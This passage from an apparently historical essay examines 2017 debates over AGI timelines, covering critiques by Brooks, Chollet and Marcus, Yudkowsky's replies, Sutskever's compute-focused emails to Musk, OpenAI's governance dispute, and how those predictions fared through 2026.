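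Brooks (2017), in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, complained of "hysteria" about how powerful AI would become and what it would do to jobs. He had read a forecast that robots would cut the number of grounds and maintenance workers in the United States from a million to 50,000 within 10 to 20 years. He pointed out that no robots were doing this work and that there had been no realistic demonstrations of it. MIT Technology Review published a shorter version, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), which is the one most people read. The table lists the seven errors he identified and the question each mainly concerns.

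| Error | Brooks's example | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Overestimating the short run and underestimating the long run | The US military nearly cancelled GPS several times in the 1980s, and now electrical grids rely on it. | When |
| Imagining magic | Isaac Newton, handed an iPhone, could not guess that it needs recharging, and might wonder if it could turn lead into gold. | Danger |
| Taking performance for competence | A program that labels a photograph "people playing Frisbee" has no idea whether a person can eat a Frisbee. | When |
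| "Suitcase words", which carry many meanings | "Learning" to use chopsticks is nothing like "learning" one's way around a city. | When |
| Assuming exponential growth will last | A $400 iPod held 10 gigabytes in 2002 and 160 in 2007. At that rate it would have held 160,000 by 2017, when the top iPhone held 256. | When |
| Hollywood scenarios | In films, one new machine appears in a world that is otherwise unchanged. | Danger |
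| Expecting fast deployment | Factories still use a type of controller introduced in 1968. | When |

Five of the seven are about timing, and most of these are good advice. The argument about deployment is especially strong for robots and cars, which people keep for decades. It is much weaker for software because, as Brooks wrote, releasing new code costs almost nothing. In the iPod example, storage stopped growing because customers had room for all their music, but it was not obvious that buyers of AI would ever decide they had enough.

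Brooks used "magic" to mean a technology so unfamiliar that nobody knows its limits. People kept telling him that he did not understand how powerful AGI would be, and he replied that this was not an argument and that nothing in the universe is without limit. He was right about the people he described, but Bostrom's case requires only a machine that is much better than people at planning and technology, and such a machine could still have limits.

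Brooks expected the world to have plenty of warning before any evil superintelligence. Merely annoying machines would come first, then "really grumpy" ones, then machines still less intelligent and less belligerent than the superintelligence, and people would adjust along the way. This is a serious reply to the idea of a sudden takeover, but it is hard to reconcile with his argument about magic, in which he called the properties of AGI "completely unknown". If they are unknown, he cannot be sure that AGI will arrive gradually, or that the earlier machines will look annoying rather than helpful.

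### Chollet on the intelligence explosion

Chollet had written Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks. In November 2017 he published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", and later changed "impossibility" to "implausibility". Good had argued that a machine able to design better machines would leave human intelligence far behind. Chollet disagreed in five steps:

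1. Intelligence is situational. A mind solves the problems of a particular body and environment, so a human brain placed in an octopus would probably not survive for long. Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems.
2. A better brain is therefore not enough. A clever person who grows up in the jungle is "but a hairless ape", and people with very high IQs do not take over the world.
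3. Most human intelligence is outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and other people. Civilisation as a whole will build superhuman AI, and no single AI will be able to do alone what took a civilisation.
4. Civilisation already improves itself. Science produces better tools, which produce better science, yet its progress has been roughly linear. Chollet thought that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950.
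5. AI will join this process as one more tool, and progress will stay roughly linear.

The fourth step depends on bottlenecks. As a field grows, researchers need longer training, specialise more narrowly and spend more effort on communication. In a later interview on the AI Podcast, François Chollet said that improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck, because "no system exists in isolation".

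Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He assessed only whether Chollet's arguments were valid and did not try to prove that an intelligence explosion would happen.

His best reply was to the first step. The theorem averages over all possible worlds, most of which are pure noise, whereas the real world has patterns. He used an old rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next toss a probability of

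(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

of coming up heads. After four heads and no tails, this is 5/6. After a thousand heads it is 1001/1002, while a learner that considers every sequence of tosses equally likely would still say 50%. The rule works for a coin with any bias, but it misses a pattern such as heads, tails, heads, tails, which a person sees at once. So some learners are more general than others in the world that exists, and nothing in the theorem makes people the most general possible. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was no admirer of the essay, called the theorem trivial and objected to anyone using it to claim something about the limits of AI.

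Yudkowsky answered the second step by pointing out that human brains are nearly identical. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than average, or ten thousand times faster, so the modest power of geniuses is poor evidence of what a machine with those advantages could do. By the same reasoning, he added, the failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets would prove that people could not reach the moon.

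He argued against the third step by citing AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed centuries of accumulated human knowledge of Go in three days of playing itself. He asked why the same could not happen with scientific reasoning. Hanson had given him the obvious answer in October, that success at one game is weak evidence about everything else. Science differs from Go, for example, because scientists often have to wait for experiments.

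The most interesting disagreement was over the fourth step. Chollet had written that no complex real-world system grows exponentially, and Yudkowsky replied that world economic output does. Yudkowsky was right, but an economy growing by 3% a year takes 23 years to double, which is too slow to be called an explosion. He also conceded that recent scientific progress had been roughly linear and blamed this on bureaucracy, without giving evidence.

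How much faster research would go depends on how much of it is thinking, a share neither man had measured. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster while their experiments did not, and guessed that progress might speed up 50 times. In a simple model where thinking and experiments take turns, a speed-up that large requires thinking to be about 98% of the work, since 1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98/1000) is about 48. If thinking is half the work, the speed-up is only about 2, no matter how fast the brains run.

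Chollet's argument therefore gives good reason to doubt that self-improvement must be explosive, but it does not justify calling an explosion impossible. The linear trend he saw in scientific progress is also weak reassurance, because science, like the chip industry, kept up a steady pace by adding researchers, and AI could make adding them far cheaper.

### Marcus's ten limits

Brooks and Chollet wrote about forecasts and self-improvement. Gary Marcus, who had questioned deep learning in the *New Yorker* in 2012, returned to the method itself in "Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal" (January 2018). He did not deny its successes in speech, images and games. He listed ten problems that he thought would keep it from producing AGI unaided:

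1. It needs huge amounts of data. A person who hears that a "schmister" is a sister between the ages of 10 and 21 can use the word immediately, without thousands of examples.
2. What it learns is shallow and transfers badly. Programs that had mastered Breakout failed when researchers raised the paddle slightly or put a wall in the middle of the screen.
3. It has no natural way to represent hierarchies, such as a sentence with clauses inside other clauses.
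4. It struggles to infer what a text leaves unstated. When researchers added one misleading sentence to each passage in a reading test, the average score of 16 programs fell from 75% to 36%.
5. Nobody can easily tell why a network with millions of weights gave a particular answer.
6. Engineers have no good way to give it knowledge they already have, for example that a polyester shirt would not make a salad.
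7. It does not distinguish causes from correlations. Children's vocabularies grow as they get taller, but height does not teach them words.
8. It presumes a stable world, and works less well where the rules keep changing, as in politics or finance.
9. It is easily fooled. One system described a parking sign covered in stickers as a refrigerator full of food and drinks.
10. It is hard to engineer with, because a network that works today comes with no guarantee that it will work in new circumstances.

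Marcus wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among several. He proposed combining it with symbol manipulation, the older approach in which programs apply explicit rules to variables, as in algebra. A rule such as "x + 0 = x" holds for every number, including numbers not in any training set. AlphaGo was already a hybrid of this sort, using neural networks within a conventional tree search.

Some of Marcus's colleagues thought the paper one-sided. Dietterich called it disappointing and said it barely addressed achievements such as machine translation. But other researchers had already raised similar problems. Sutskever's private list of unsolved problems from February 2016 had included transfer between tasks and poor performance with language, and Amodei and colleagues had written about confident mistakes in unfamiliar situations. Marcus disagreed with the people at OpenAI mainly about how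 to solve these problems.

He qualified most of his ten headings with the words "thus far". He had shown that the networks of 2017 had these faults, but not that larger networks with more data would keep them. He suspected that deep learning was approaching a wall, and quoted Chollet, who saw diminishing returns in vision and speech, but the ten problems alone could not establish that it was. They also have little bearing on whether AGI would be dangerous, since a system that is opaque, easily fooled and unable to tell causes from correlations is not obviously safer than one without these faults.

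### The fire alarm

All three critics relied partly on an experienced researcher's sense that AGI is a long way off. Yudkowsky attacked that kind of evidence in "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence", which MIRI published in October 2017.

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time. Those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time, and five of eight groups of three real students never reported it. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm not only provides evidence of a fire but also makes it socially acceptable to get up and leave. He thought AGI would have no such signal. There would be signs that it was coming, but people would always be able to dispute them, and a researcher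 who took them seriously too early would look foolish.

Yudkowsky thought that experts could not serve as the alarm by announcing when AGI was close, because even the people who make a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and in 1942 he produced one. In a more recent case reported by Metz, LeCun said two weeks before DeepMind revealed AlphaGo that such a machine was unlikely to exist, although it had already beaten Fan Hui and LeCun's own laboratory was working on Go.

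Yudkowsky argued that researchers judge how far off AGI is by imagining how they would build it with the tools they have. That feels equally impossible whether the missing tools are five years away or fifty. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of experts would say "it is very far off" if AGI were fifty years away, and 90% would say so if it were ten years away. Hearing an expert say so would then shift the odds towards the later date by a factor of only 95 ÷ 90, or about 1.06.

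Brooks would dispute those numbers, and he could name what was missing rather than relying on a feeling alone. He wrote that AGI research mostly seemed stuck on the same problems in reasoning and common sense that AI had faced for at least 50 years, which is some evidence that those problems are hard. Yudkowsky's historical examples are also selective. He left out the inventions that experts correctly considered distant, and forecasts about AI have more often been too early than too late.

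But Brooks weakened his own case against expecting steady further gains. He called deep learning an "isolated event", thirty years in the making, but added that more such events might come and that no law fixes how often. Anyone who accepts that cannot be confident that the next one is far away. Yudkowsky had the better argument on this point, though it supports only wide uncertainty about when AGI would arrive. He said himself that the lack of an alarm did not show that AGI was near.

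Yudkowsky also described a more demanding way to question experts. At a conference where most of a distinguished panel agreed that AGI was very far off, he asked the panelists to name the least impressive achievement they were very confident nobody could manage within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, much more tentatively than before. One named a robot that could put away clean dishes without breaking them. The other was confident that programs would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. A few months later, a new result came unexpectedly close to 80%.

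On 1 January 2018, Brooks published *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018), a long list of dated forecasts that he promised to check every year. He wrote that people tend to underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after its first demonstration. He predicted that no robot would seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

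## OpenAI's private case for reaching AGI through computing power, 2017

By the time Brooks, Chollet and Marcus published their doubts about AGI, OpenAI's leaders had spent months arguing over who would control it. They thought it might arrive within a decade, mainly because of computing power. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, argued for this view in emails to Elon Musk and Greg Brockman on 12 June and 12 July 2017. OpenAI published the emails during its legal dispute with Musk.

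In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that large clusters of computers mattered less than powerful ideas. According to OpenAI, its leaders changed their minds in early 2017, when they began calculating how much compute AGI might need. They concluded that it would cost billions of dollars a year.

### One large experiment instead of many small ones

In the June email, Sutskever wrote that a lab can use a cluster to run many experiments at once or to finish one big experiment quickly. He thought 95% of progress came from big experiments run quickly.

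Suppose training a network takes 100 days on one machine. A laboratory with 100 machines could always train 100 different networks at once, but it had to wait 100 days for the results. If it can divide one network's training among all the machines without losing efficiency, it gets a result in one day and can correct its mistakes the next.

Sutskever wrote that several groups had recently learned to combine hundreds of processors on a single experiment, making it 100 times bigger than one machine could manage in about the same time. Before then, a university could compete with Google, whose only advantage was the number of experiments it could run. He estimated that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to be competitive was now 10 to 100 times larger.

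His example was Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI was training a program for a simpler one-on-one version, and every experiment already used more than 1,000 processor cores. The full game would need experiments at least ten times as large. Sutskever asked for ten times as many GPUs within two months, and Musk replied that they should find the cheapest way "to ensure compute power is not a constraint".

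The 95% figure was Sutskever's impression, not a measurement. He had better evidence that researchers could now split training across many GPUs, because Facebook had just shown that 256 of them could train a large image network almost 256 times as fast as one.

### From faster computers to AGI

Sutskever called the July email "The business of building AGI". His argument has five steps:

1. People think a problem is hard when clever researchers have failed at it for a long time. But neural networks, one of the earliest and simplest ideas in AI, had been right all along and had only lacked modern hardware.
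2. Breakthroughs have consistently come from models that take 7 to 10 days to train. If an experiment takes longer, researchers cannot keep all of it in their heads. If it takes less time, they use a bigger model.
3. Hardware therefore determines what researchers can discover. A model that needs a year of training is out of reach until computers can train it in about a week.
4. Many processors can now share one experiment, so a laboratory can buy its way to bigger models.
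5. Given enough hardware to run the relevant experiments in 7 to 10 days, researchers will find the algorithms that AGI still needs.

He compared computers to particle accelerators. Physics is more than a contest to build the biggest accelerator, he wrote, but no amount of cleverness will reveal how the universe works if the accelerator is too small.

The first step is a good reply to people who treated AI's long record of failure as proof that AGI was far away. If earlier researchers had the right idea but their computers were much too slow, their failures are weak evidence of what faster computers would allow. The second step is only roughly true. AlexNet trained for five to six days, and the first version of AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind revealed three months after the email, trained for three. But the exact number matters little, because the argument requires only that researchers' patience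 have some limit.

The fifth step has the least support. Sutskever took his evidence from breakthroughs, which by definition exclude problems where researchers had enough hardware but no algorithm that worked. His physics comparison has the same weakness. The Large Hadron Collider confirmed the Higgs boson in 2012, but physicists did not then quickly work out the rest. Sutskever could answer that the collider was still too small, but he could say that after any failure.

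### Tenfold a year

OpenAI had 600 GPUs, and Sutskever wanted 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that they would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. He wrote that spending on hardware would then have to grow exponentially, but that there was reason to believe AGI would need less than $10 billion in hardware in total. The published email contains no calculation for that figure.

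He also expected deep learning hardware to become ten times faster every year for the next four to five years. Chips in general had improved much more slowly, with performance roughly doubling every two years. Sutskever reasoned that a neural network, like the brain, can do many calculations at once, and that companies were designing new chips to take advantage of this. The table compares the two rates.

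| Time elapsed | Speed if it grows tenfold every year | Speed if it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 times | 1.4 times |
| 2 years | 100 times | 2 times |
| 4 years | 10,000 times | 4 times |
| 5 years | 100,000 times | 5.7 times |

At the slower rate, a 10,000-fold improvement takes about 27 years. If Sutskever was right, a 12-hour experiment on 2021 chips could do as much calculation as the same number of 2017 chips could do in almost 14 years.

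His dates are very sensitive to this forecast. If speed only tripled every year, which would still be extremely rapid growth, it would be 81 times higher after four years, and the 10,000-fold improvement would take more than eight years.

### Missing ideas and self-play

Sutskever did not think that hardware alone would be enough. He wrote that researchers were "still missing several key ideas" and put them as questions:

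- How can a system use what it understands about one thing to learn another, for example by learning to count, then to multiply, then to solve word problems?
- How can researchers build systems that are curious?
- How can a system discover the underlying causes of things, as a scientist does?
- How can it apply familiar concepts in situations that its training did not cover?

All of these except curiosity resemble limits in the list Marcus published six months later. Marcus wanted to combine deep learning with a different method, but Sutskever expected bigger experiments to lead researchers to the answers. Sutskever's list no longer included unsupervised learning and language, which he had listed as unsolved problems in February 2016.

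He thought the most promising experiments used self-play, with many programs competing in a simulated world. In the June email he compared the programs to a group of children, who find one another challenging because they are about equally clever. The same would be true of a group of superintelligences. Since every player's opponents improve along with it, the way to keep winning is "to become more and more intelligent, without bound". OpenAI was already training simulated ant-shaped robots to wrestle, and other programs to develop a language of their own.

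However, competition rewards whatever wins the particular game, which need not be general intelligence, as AlphaGo Zero soon showed. OpenAI's Dota program had a related problem. By July it had beaten a test player whom Sutskever ranked in the top 30 in North America, but people could still defeat it "by playing weirdly", presumably because its training had included too few strange strategies. Eight days later Sutskever reported that such play no longer worked, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

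Dario Amodei, who had moved from Google Brain to OpenAI, went further than Sutskever in playing down new ideas. He described an old memo of his, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", to the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei had written that clever new techniques mattered very little compared with about seven factors:

- the amount of compute;
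- the amount of data;
- the quality and breadth of the data;
- the length of training;
- a goal for training that still works at a very large scale;
- two technical matters that keep the calculations numerically stable.

Amodei dated the memo to 2017, but he also recalled that OpenAI's first GPT language model had just come out when he wrote it, and that model was released in June 2018. If the later date is right, the memo is not evidence of what OpenAI's researchers believed in 2017. He also gave data a much larger role than Sutskever did in his emails. Programs that learn by self-play produce their own data, so Sutskever had less reason to worry about running short.

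### The timetable

Sutskever attached dates to many of his expectations. The table combines those in the two emails.

| When | What he expected |
|---|---|
| Mid-July 2017 | OpenAI's program masters one-against-one Dota 2. |
| End of August 2017 | OpenAI completely solves the problem of adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a network. |
| December 2017 | A robot hand solves a Rubik's cube, spins a pen or rotates a pair of Chinese exercise balls. |
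| July 2020 | Robotics is "completely solved", AI has proved a long-standing unproven theorem, AI systems consistently win programming competitions, and there are convincing chatbots, though none passes the Turing test. |
| 2021 at the earliest | An overnight experiment uses enough compute to produce AGI, if researchers have the right algorithm. |
| 2 to 4 years after that | Researchers find the algorithm. |

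The last two rows put AGI between 2023 and 2025 if everything went as quickly as possible. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, machine learning researchers' combined forecast gave machines a 10% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2025, and a 50% chance by 2061. The wider field therefore considered Sutskever's earliest dates unlikely but possible. But he was much more confident than the field, writing that finding the algorithm "will actually happen" once the compute was there. They also differed widely on mathematics, where he expected a major proof within three years and the survey respondents thought machines were 43 years from producing publishable research.

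The heads of laboratories were usually vaguer in public. When OpenAI launched, its founders said only that it was hard to predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind spoke of preparing for the coming decades. His co-founder Shane Legg was an exception. He had published an estimate of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, a few years later than Sutskever's private dates.

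But Sutskever was writing to his main funder. He ended his list of requirements by saying that most of them would need "large amounts of capital", and Musk had already told his colleagues that he wanted urgency. A forecast of AGI in the 2060s would have weakened the case for buying 4,400 GPUs. Sutskever may therefore have sounded more optimistic in these emails than he would have with a colleague who wasn't funding the work.

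The plan was for winning a race to AGI, and safety had a small place in it. Sutskever named four requirements for "the business of building safe AGI": the best results in the field every year, more GPUs, more staff and "an overwhelming hardware advantage". None of them concerns how to make AGI safe. He did want OpenAI to be able to set "the initial conditions under which AGI is born", which was Altman's original reason for founding the laboratory.

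### Compute at DeepMind and Google Brain

Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 GPUs and Facebook's laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. He wrote that DeepMind gave each researcher 50 GPUs for exploratory work and had rented 5,000 from Brain for AlphaGo. He attributed Brain's impressive results to its having 10 to 100 times as many GPUs as anyone else, although by his own figures it had only five to seven times as many as Facebook. He had worked at Brain and may have had good sources, but he was a competitor and made these estimates in a request for more hardware.

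Google's published work gives some support to his account. Earlier in 2017, Google had used about a hundred times the normal amount of compute to let a program search for a good network design, which usually takes researchers a lot of time. Google was willing to try replacing human ideas with computation, at least in that case.

DeepMind publicly stressed algorithms. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that their ambition was to create algorithms that reach superhuman performance "with no human input". Hassabis said the new program showed how much progress DeepMind could make "even with less computing power" (quoted in Future of Life Institute, 2017).

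He probably meant the hardware the finished program needs to play, because training took an enormous amount of computation. AlphaGo Zero's first 4.9 million training games come to nearly 1.2 trillion simulations, at about 150 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move. In December DeepMind announced AlphaZero, a more general version that also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi. *Truth From Zero?* (2017), a post on a computer science blog, described AlphaZero's ingredients as the rules of a game and "copious hardware".

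DeepMind depended on large amounts of compute, and Legg had based his forecasts partly on computing power since 2009. It is much less clear whether DeepMind's leaders agreed with Sutskever that compute was the main obstacle to AGI. Musk's lawsuit exposed OpenAI's internal correspondence but little of Google's, so there is little public record of what the leaders of DeepMind and Brain told one another in 2017.

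### From a hardware budget to a for-profit company

OpenAI's income in 2017 was about $33 million, nearly all of it donations, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Sutskever's upper limit of $10 billion for hardware was about 300 times as much, so if he was right about compute, a charity of that size could not build AGI.

Musk also had doubts about OpenAI's non-profit structure. In December 2016 he had written to colleagues at his company Neuralink that DeepMind was moving very fast and that making OpenAI a non-profit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". On 13 July 2017, the day after Sutskever's email, Brockman met Musk to discuss a merger with Cerebras, a start-up that designed AI chips. Sutskever had written that exclusive access to Cerebras's chips would put OpenAI far ahead. Brockman and Musk also discussed OpenAI's structure,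 and Brockman reported afterwards that Musk thought the non-profit had been right early on but might no longer be. Brockman and Sutskever agreed.

A week later Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Brockman replied with a three-stage path: a non-profit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company for research and hardware from 2018, and eventually a "government project", with two question marks for the date. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at one-on-one Dota. Musk wrote that night that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the victory "the triggering event".

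Everyone now wanted a company, but they could not agree on who would run it. On 28 August Shivon Zilis, a go-between, sent Musk notes on what Brockman and Sutskever wanted. They hoped to raise much more than $100 million, since the data centre alone would cost that much. They were willing to give Musk a lot of control for two or three years, but their one firm condition was a guarantee that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk replied that this was "very annoying" and that they should go and start a company. Around the same time he withheld his usual quarterly donation of $5 million.

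In September, Brockman and Sutskever proposed giving Musk 51.2% of the shares and 11.01% each to themselves and Altman. Musk wanted to appoint four directors, with the other three founders holding three seats between them. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that this would change quickly. His four seats would be a majority on a board of seven but a quarter of a board of 16, the size he had in mind if the board ended up "deciding the fate of the world".

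This offer was less generous than it sounded, because Musk would have appointed four directors, and any two directors could have stopped the board from growing. Under his rules, each new director needed the approval of all but one of the existing ones.

### The "AGI dictatorship" letter

On 15 September Musk's wealth manager registered the new company as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Five days later Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want such control, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, while admitting that he hated the job.

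They wrote that they shared Musk's worry that DeepMind's Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and they objected to Musk's proposal for the same reason. They argued that it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to, especially when other structures would avoid the risk. They did not expect him to give up control later. They also did not think that their freedom to leave would restrain him, because a company close to AGI would matter more than any individual in it.

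The letter's concern about Musk controlling AGI makes sense only if AGI might come fairly soon. Sutskever was risking OpenAI's funding by raising it, which is some evidence that he believed what he had told Musk in July. But he and Brockman admitted that they had not seriously considered what success would mean, because doing so had seemed "hubristic". They compared themselves to AI experts who dismiss safety because they do not believe that they will build AGI. Sutskever was only starting to think about who should own AGI two months after he had set out a budget for it.

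They also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was truly his main motivation. Musk replied nine minutes after they sent the letter. He called it "the final straw" and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit.

Musk disputes that the others acted on principle, and Brockman's private notes give him some support. According to Fortune (2026), Brockman wrote in September 2017 that this was their only chance "to get out from Elon", and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He and Sutskever also conceded in the letter that the prospect of financial returns within two or three years had influenced their decisions. Both fear of a dictatorship and hope of getting rich gave them reason to resist Musk's terms, and the notes do not show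 which mattered more.

Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports Altman's later testimony that Musk, discussing what would happen to his control of the company, said that maybe he should pass it to his children. Altman was a defendant in the case.

### Ten billion dollars

The founders returned to the non-profit and tried to raise money for it. At a meeting in November they told Musk they would eventually need $10 billion. According to Brockman's notes, printed in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Musk said that donors who saw that figure would "run to the hills". He complained that he had not expected to provide 70% of the cash.

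Brockman and Sutskever both expected hardware to be decisive in the long run, but neither thought it was the only thing slowing OpenAI down in 2017. In the same notes, Brockman wrote that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018, and that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". Sutskever had said in July that the number of smart people trying out ideas was now holding OpenAI back.

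The notes became important in the lawsuit because of what Brockman wrote about honesty. He did not want to tell Musk that they were committed to the non-profit, because if they set up a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". Musk's lawyers treated this as evidence of deception. OpenAI maintains that Brockman and Sutskever refused to make the commitment because it might have been false. The longer extract allows that reading, but Brockman also wrote that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end".

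By January 2018 Musk thought OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He sought advice from Andrej Karpathy, whom he had hired away from OpenAI to work on Tesla's self-driving cars. Karpathy estimated that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting compute. He strongly suspected that computing power was necessary for AGI "and possibly even sufficient", and pointed out that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. He also worried that by publishing its advances, OpenAI might be helping Google, which could copy them at once and run them on far more hardware.

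Karpathy recommended attaching OpenAI to Tesla, whose car sales could pay for the research, and Musk agreed the next morning. About an hour before Karpathy wrote, Brockman had written to Musk that OpenAI should expand and try its best to remain a non-profit. Brockman thought that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might come within ten years. He also wanted more work on safety, because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He believed that OpenAI was on course to solve the problem in broad outline within three years.

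Musk left OpenAI in February 2018 to pursue AGI at Tesla, the only organisation he thought could raise enough money. By late March, Altman was working on an investment for four or five large companies, with their returns capped at 50 times what they put in.

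## How the claims of 2015–2017 have fared, 2018–2026

Many of the dates that researchers predicted in these years have now passed. The easiest predictions to score come from the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues. They asked machine learning researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and about when AI would be able to do 32 narrower tasks.

### The 32 tasks

Respondents had to count a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. When Levermore (2023) checked the forecasts in February 2023, he judged that laboratories had publicly done 10 of the 32 tasks, while the forecasts had implied about 9.

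He also gave the forecasts a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Someone who gives an 80% chance to an event that then happens scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 on it, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. The median forecasts did only a little better than that, at 0.21. But as a group they were neither too early nor too late, since they would have scored worse if respondents had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, or two-thirds as long.

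That count is now almost four years old. Half of the respondents had estimated the probability that AI would be able to do each task within ten years, and the medians that AI Impacts published add up to about 13 tasks by mid-2026. Levermore had left out translation, reading aloud and writing a good school essay, all of which current systems do well. Adding those three raises his count from 10 to 13, before including mathematics.

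The total was about right, but the order was badly wrong. The table's dates are medians from the other half of the respondents, who named years, so they differ slightly from the survey's combined forecasts.

| Task | Even chance by | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | Done by February 2023 |
| Beat the best players at Angry Birds | 2020 | Not done by February 2023 |
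| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About the end of 2021 | Not done by February 2023 |
| Write short, readable Python programs | 2026 | Done by February 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | Within reach by 2026 |
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2066 | Largely done in October 2026 |

Respondents expected machines to manage the theorem task more than forty years after the laundry task. In October 2026 OpenAI posted hundreds of mathematical manuscripts at once, many with computer-checked proofs. But the task as worded also required the machine to think of the theorems itself, and Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had supplied about 4,000 problems. It is therefore not clear that machines have done the whole task. The median respondent had given them a 5% chance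 of doing so by 2026.

In 2023 Levermore argued that the experts knew which areas would progress fastest, because randomly shuffling their dates among the tasks gave a much worse score of 0.31. He also noted that writing and coding were ahead of the forecasts, while games and robots were behind them. Results in mathematics have since made his argument much weaker.

### Legg's and Sutskever's dates

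Shane Legg had estimated that 2025 was the most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, but the year ended without it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg co-wrote, still says human-level AI may come "perhaps within the next decade or less".

Missing the year Legg thought most likely counts only slightly against his forecast. The skewed probability distribution he described at the end of 2011 implies a roughly 45% chance that human-level AI would exist by now, so he thought its absence slightly more likely than not. It is too early to judge his estimate of a 50% chance by 2028.

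Ilya Sutskever's private predictions of 2017 were much more specific, and most of them came late.

| Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples completely solved | August 2017 | Has not come |
| Robot hand solves a Rubik's cube, or does a similar trick | December 2017 | October 2019 |
| Convincing chatbots | July 2020 | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
| AI consistently wins programming competitions | July 2020 | About 2025 |
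| AI proves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | 2026 at the latest |
| Robotics "completely solved" | July 2020 | Has not come |
| AGI, if all went as fast as possible | 2023 to 2025 | Has not come |

An OpenAI system solved all twelve problems at the 2025 world finals of the main university programming contest, which no human team managed. Sutskever had also predicted, correctly, that no chatbot would pass the Turing test by 2020. Jones and Bergen reported the first convincing pass in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), in which judges took one model for the human 73% of the time.

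He had allowed three years for chatbots, contests and theorems, and they took between five and nine, roughly two to three times as long. If his dates for AGI slipped by the same factor, it would arrive between about 2028 and 2042. There is no particular reason to expect the same factor, and his robotics forecast slipped by a larger one. On 20 July 2017 he wrote that the robot hand could already solve the cube in simulation and that the "physical robot will do same in September", according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. The physical hand needed two more years, and OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2021.

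Sutskever had expected the hardware for deep learning to become ten times faster every year. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of "effective compute", which also includes spending and better algorithms. They multiply three yearly factors:

1.5 (computation per dollar) × 2.5 (spending on hardware) × 3 (efficiency of algorithms) ≈ 11.

So his number was nearly right, but his reason for it was wrong. Chips improved at about their usual pace, while companies bought far more of them and researchers found ways to get the same results with less computation. On a logarithmic scale, better algorithms account for about 45% of the growth and better chips for only 17%. Genewein and colleagues add that most of the gain in algorithms came from many small changes that added up, much as Yoshua Bengio had described the field in 2016.

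Sutskever was also wrong to think that programs competing in simulated worlds offered the best path to general intelligence. The most general systems are instead networks that first learn to predict enormous amounts of text and then train by trial and error. Yann LeCun's cake analogy, in which most learning happens without labels, was more accurate, although he did not expect text to be enough.

### How far away it was

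Andrew Ng had spoken of hundreds or thousands of years before AI could turn evil, and Rodney Brooks of centuries. Neither forecast a particular test score, so nobody can refute them outright until such a machine exists. But events since 2025 make a timescale of centuries very hard to defend.

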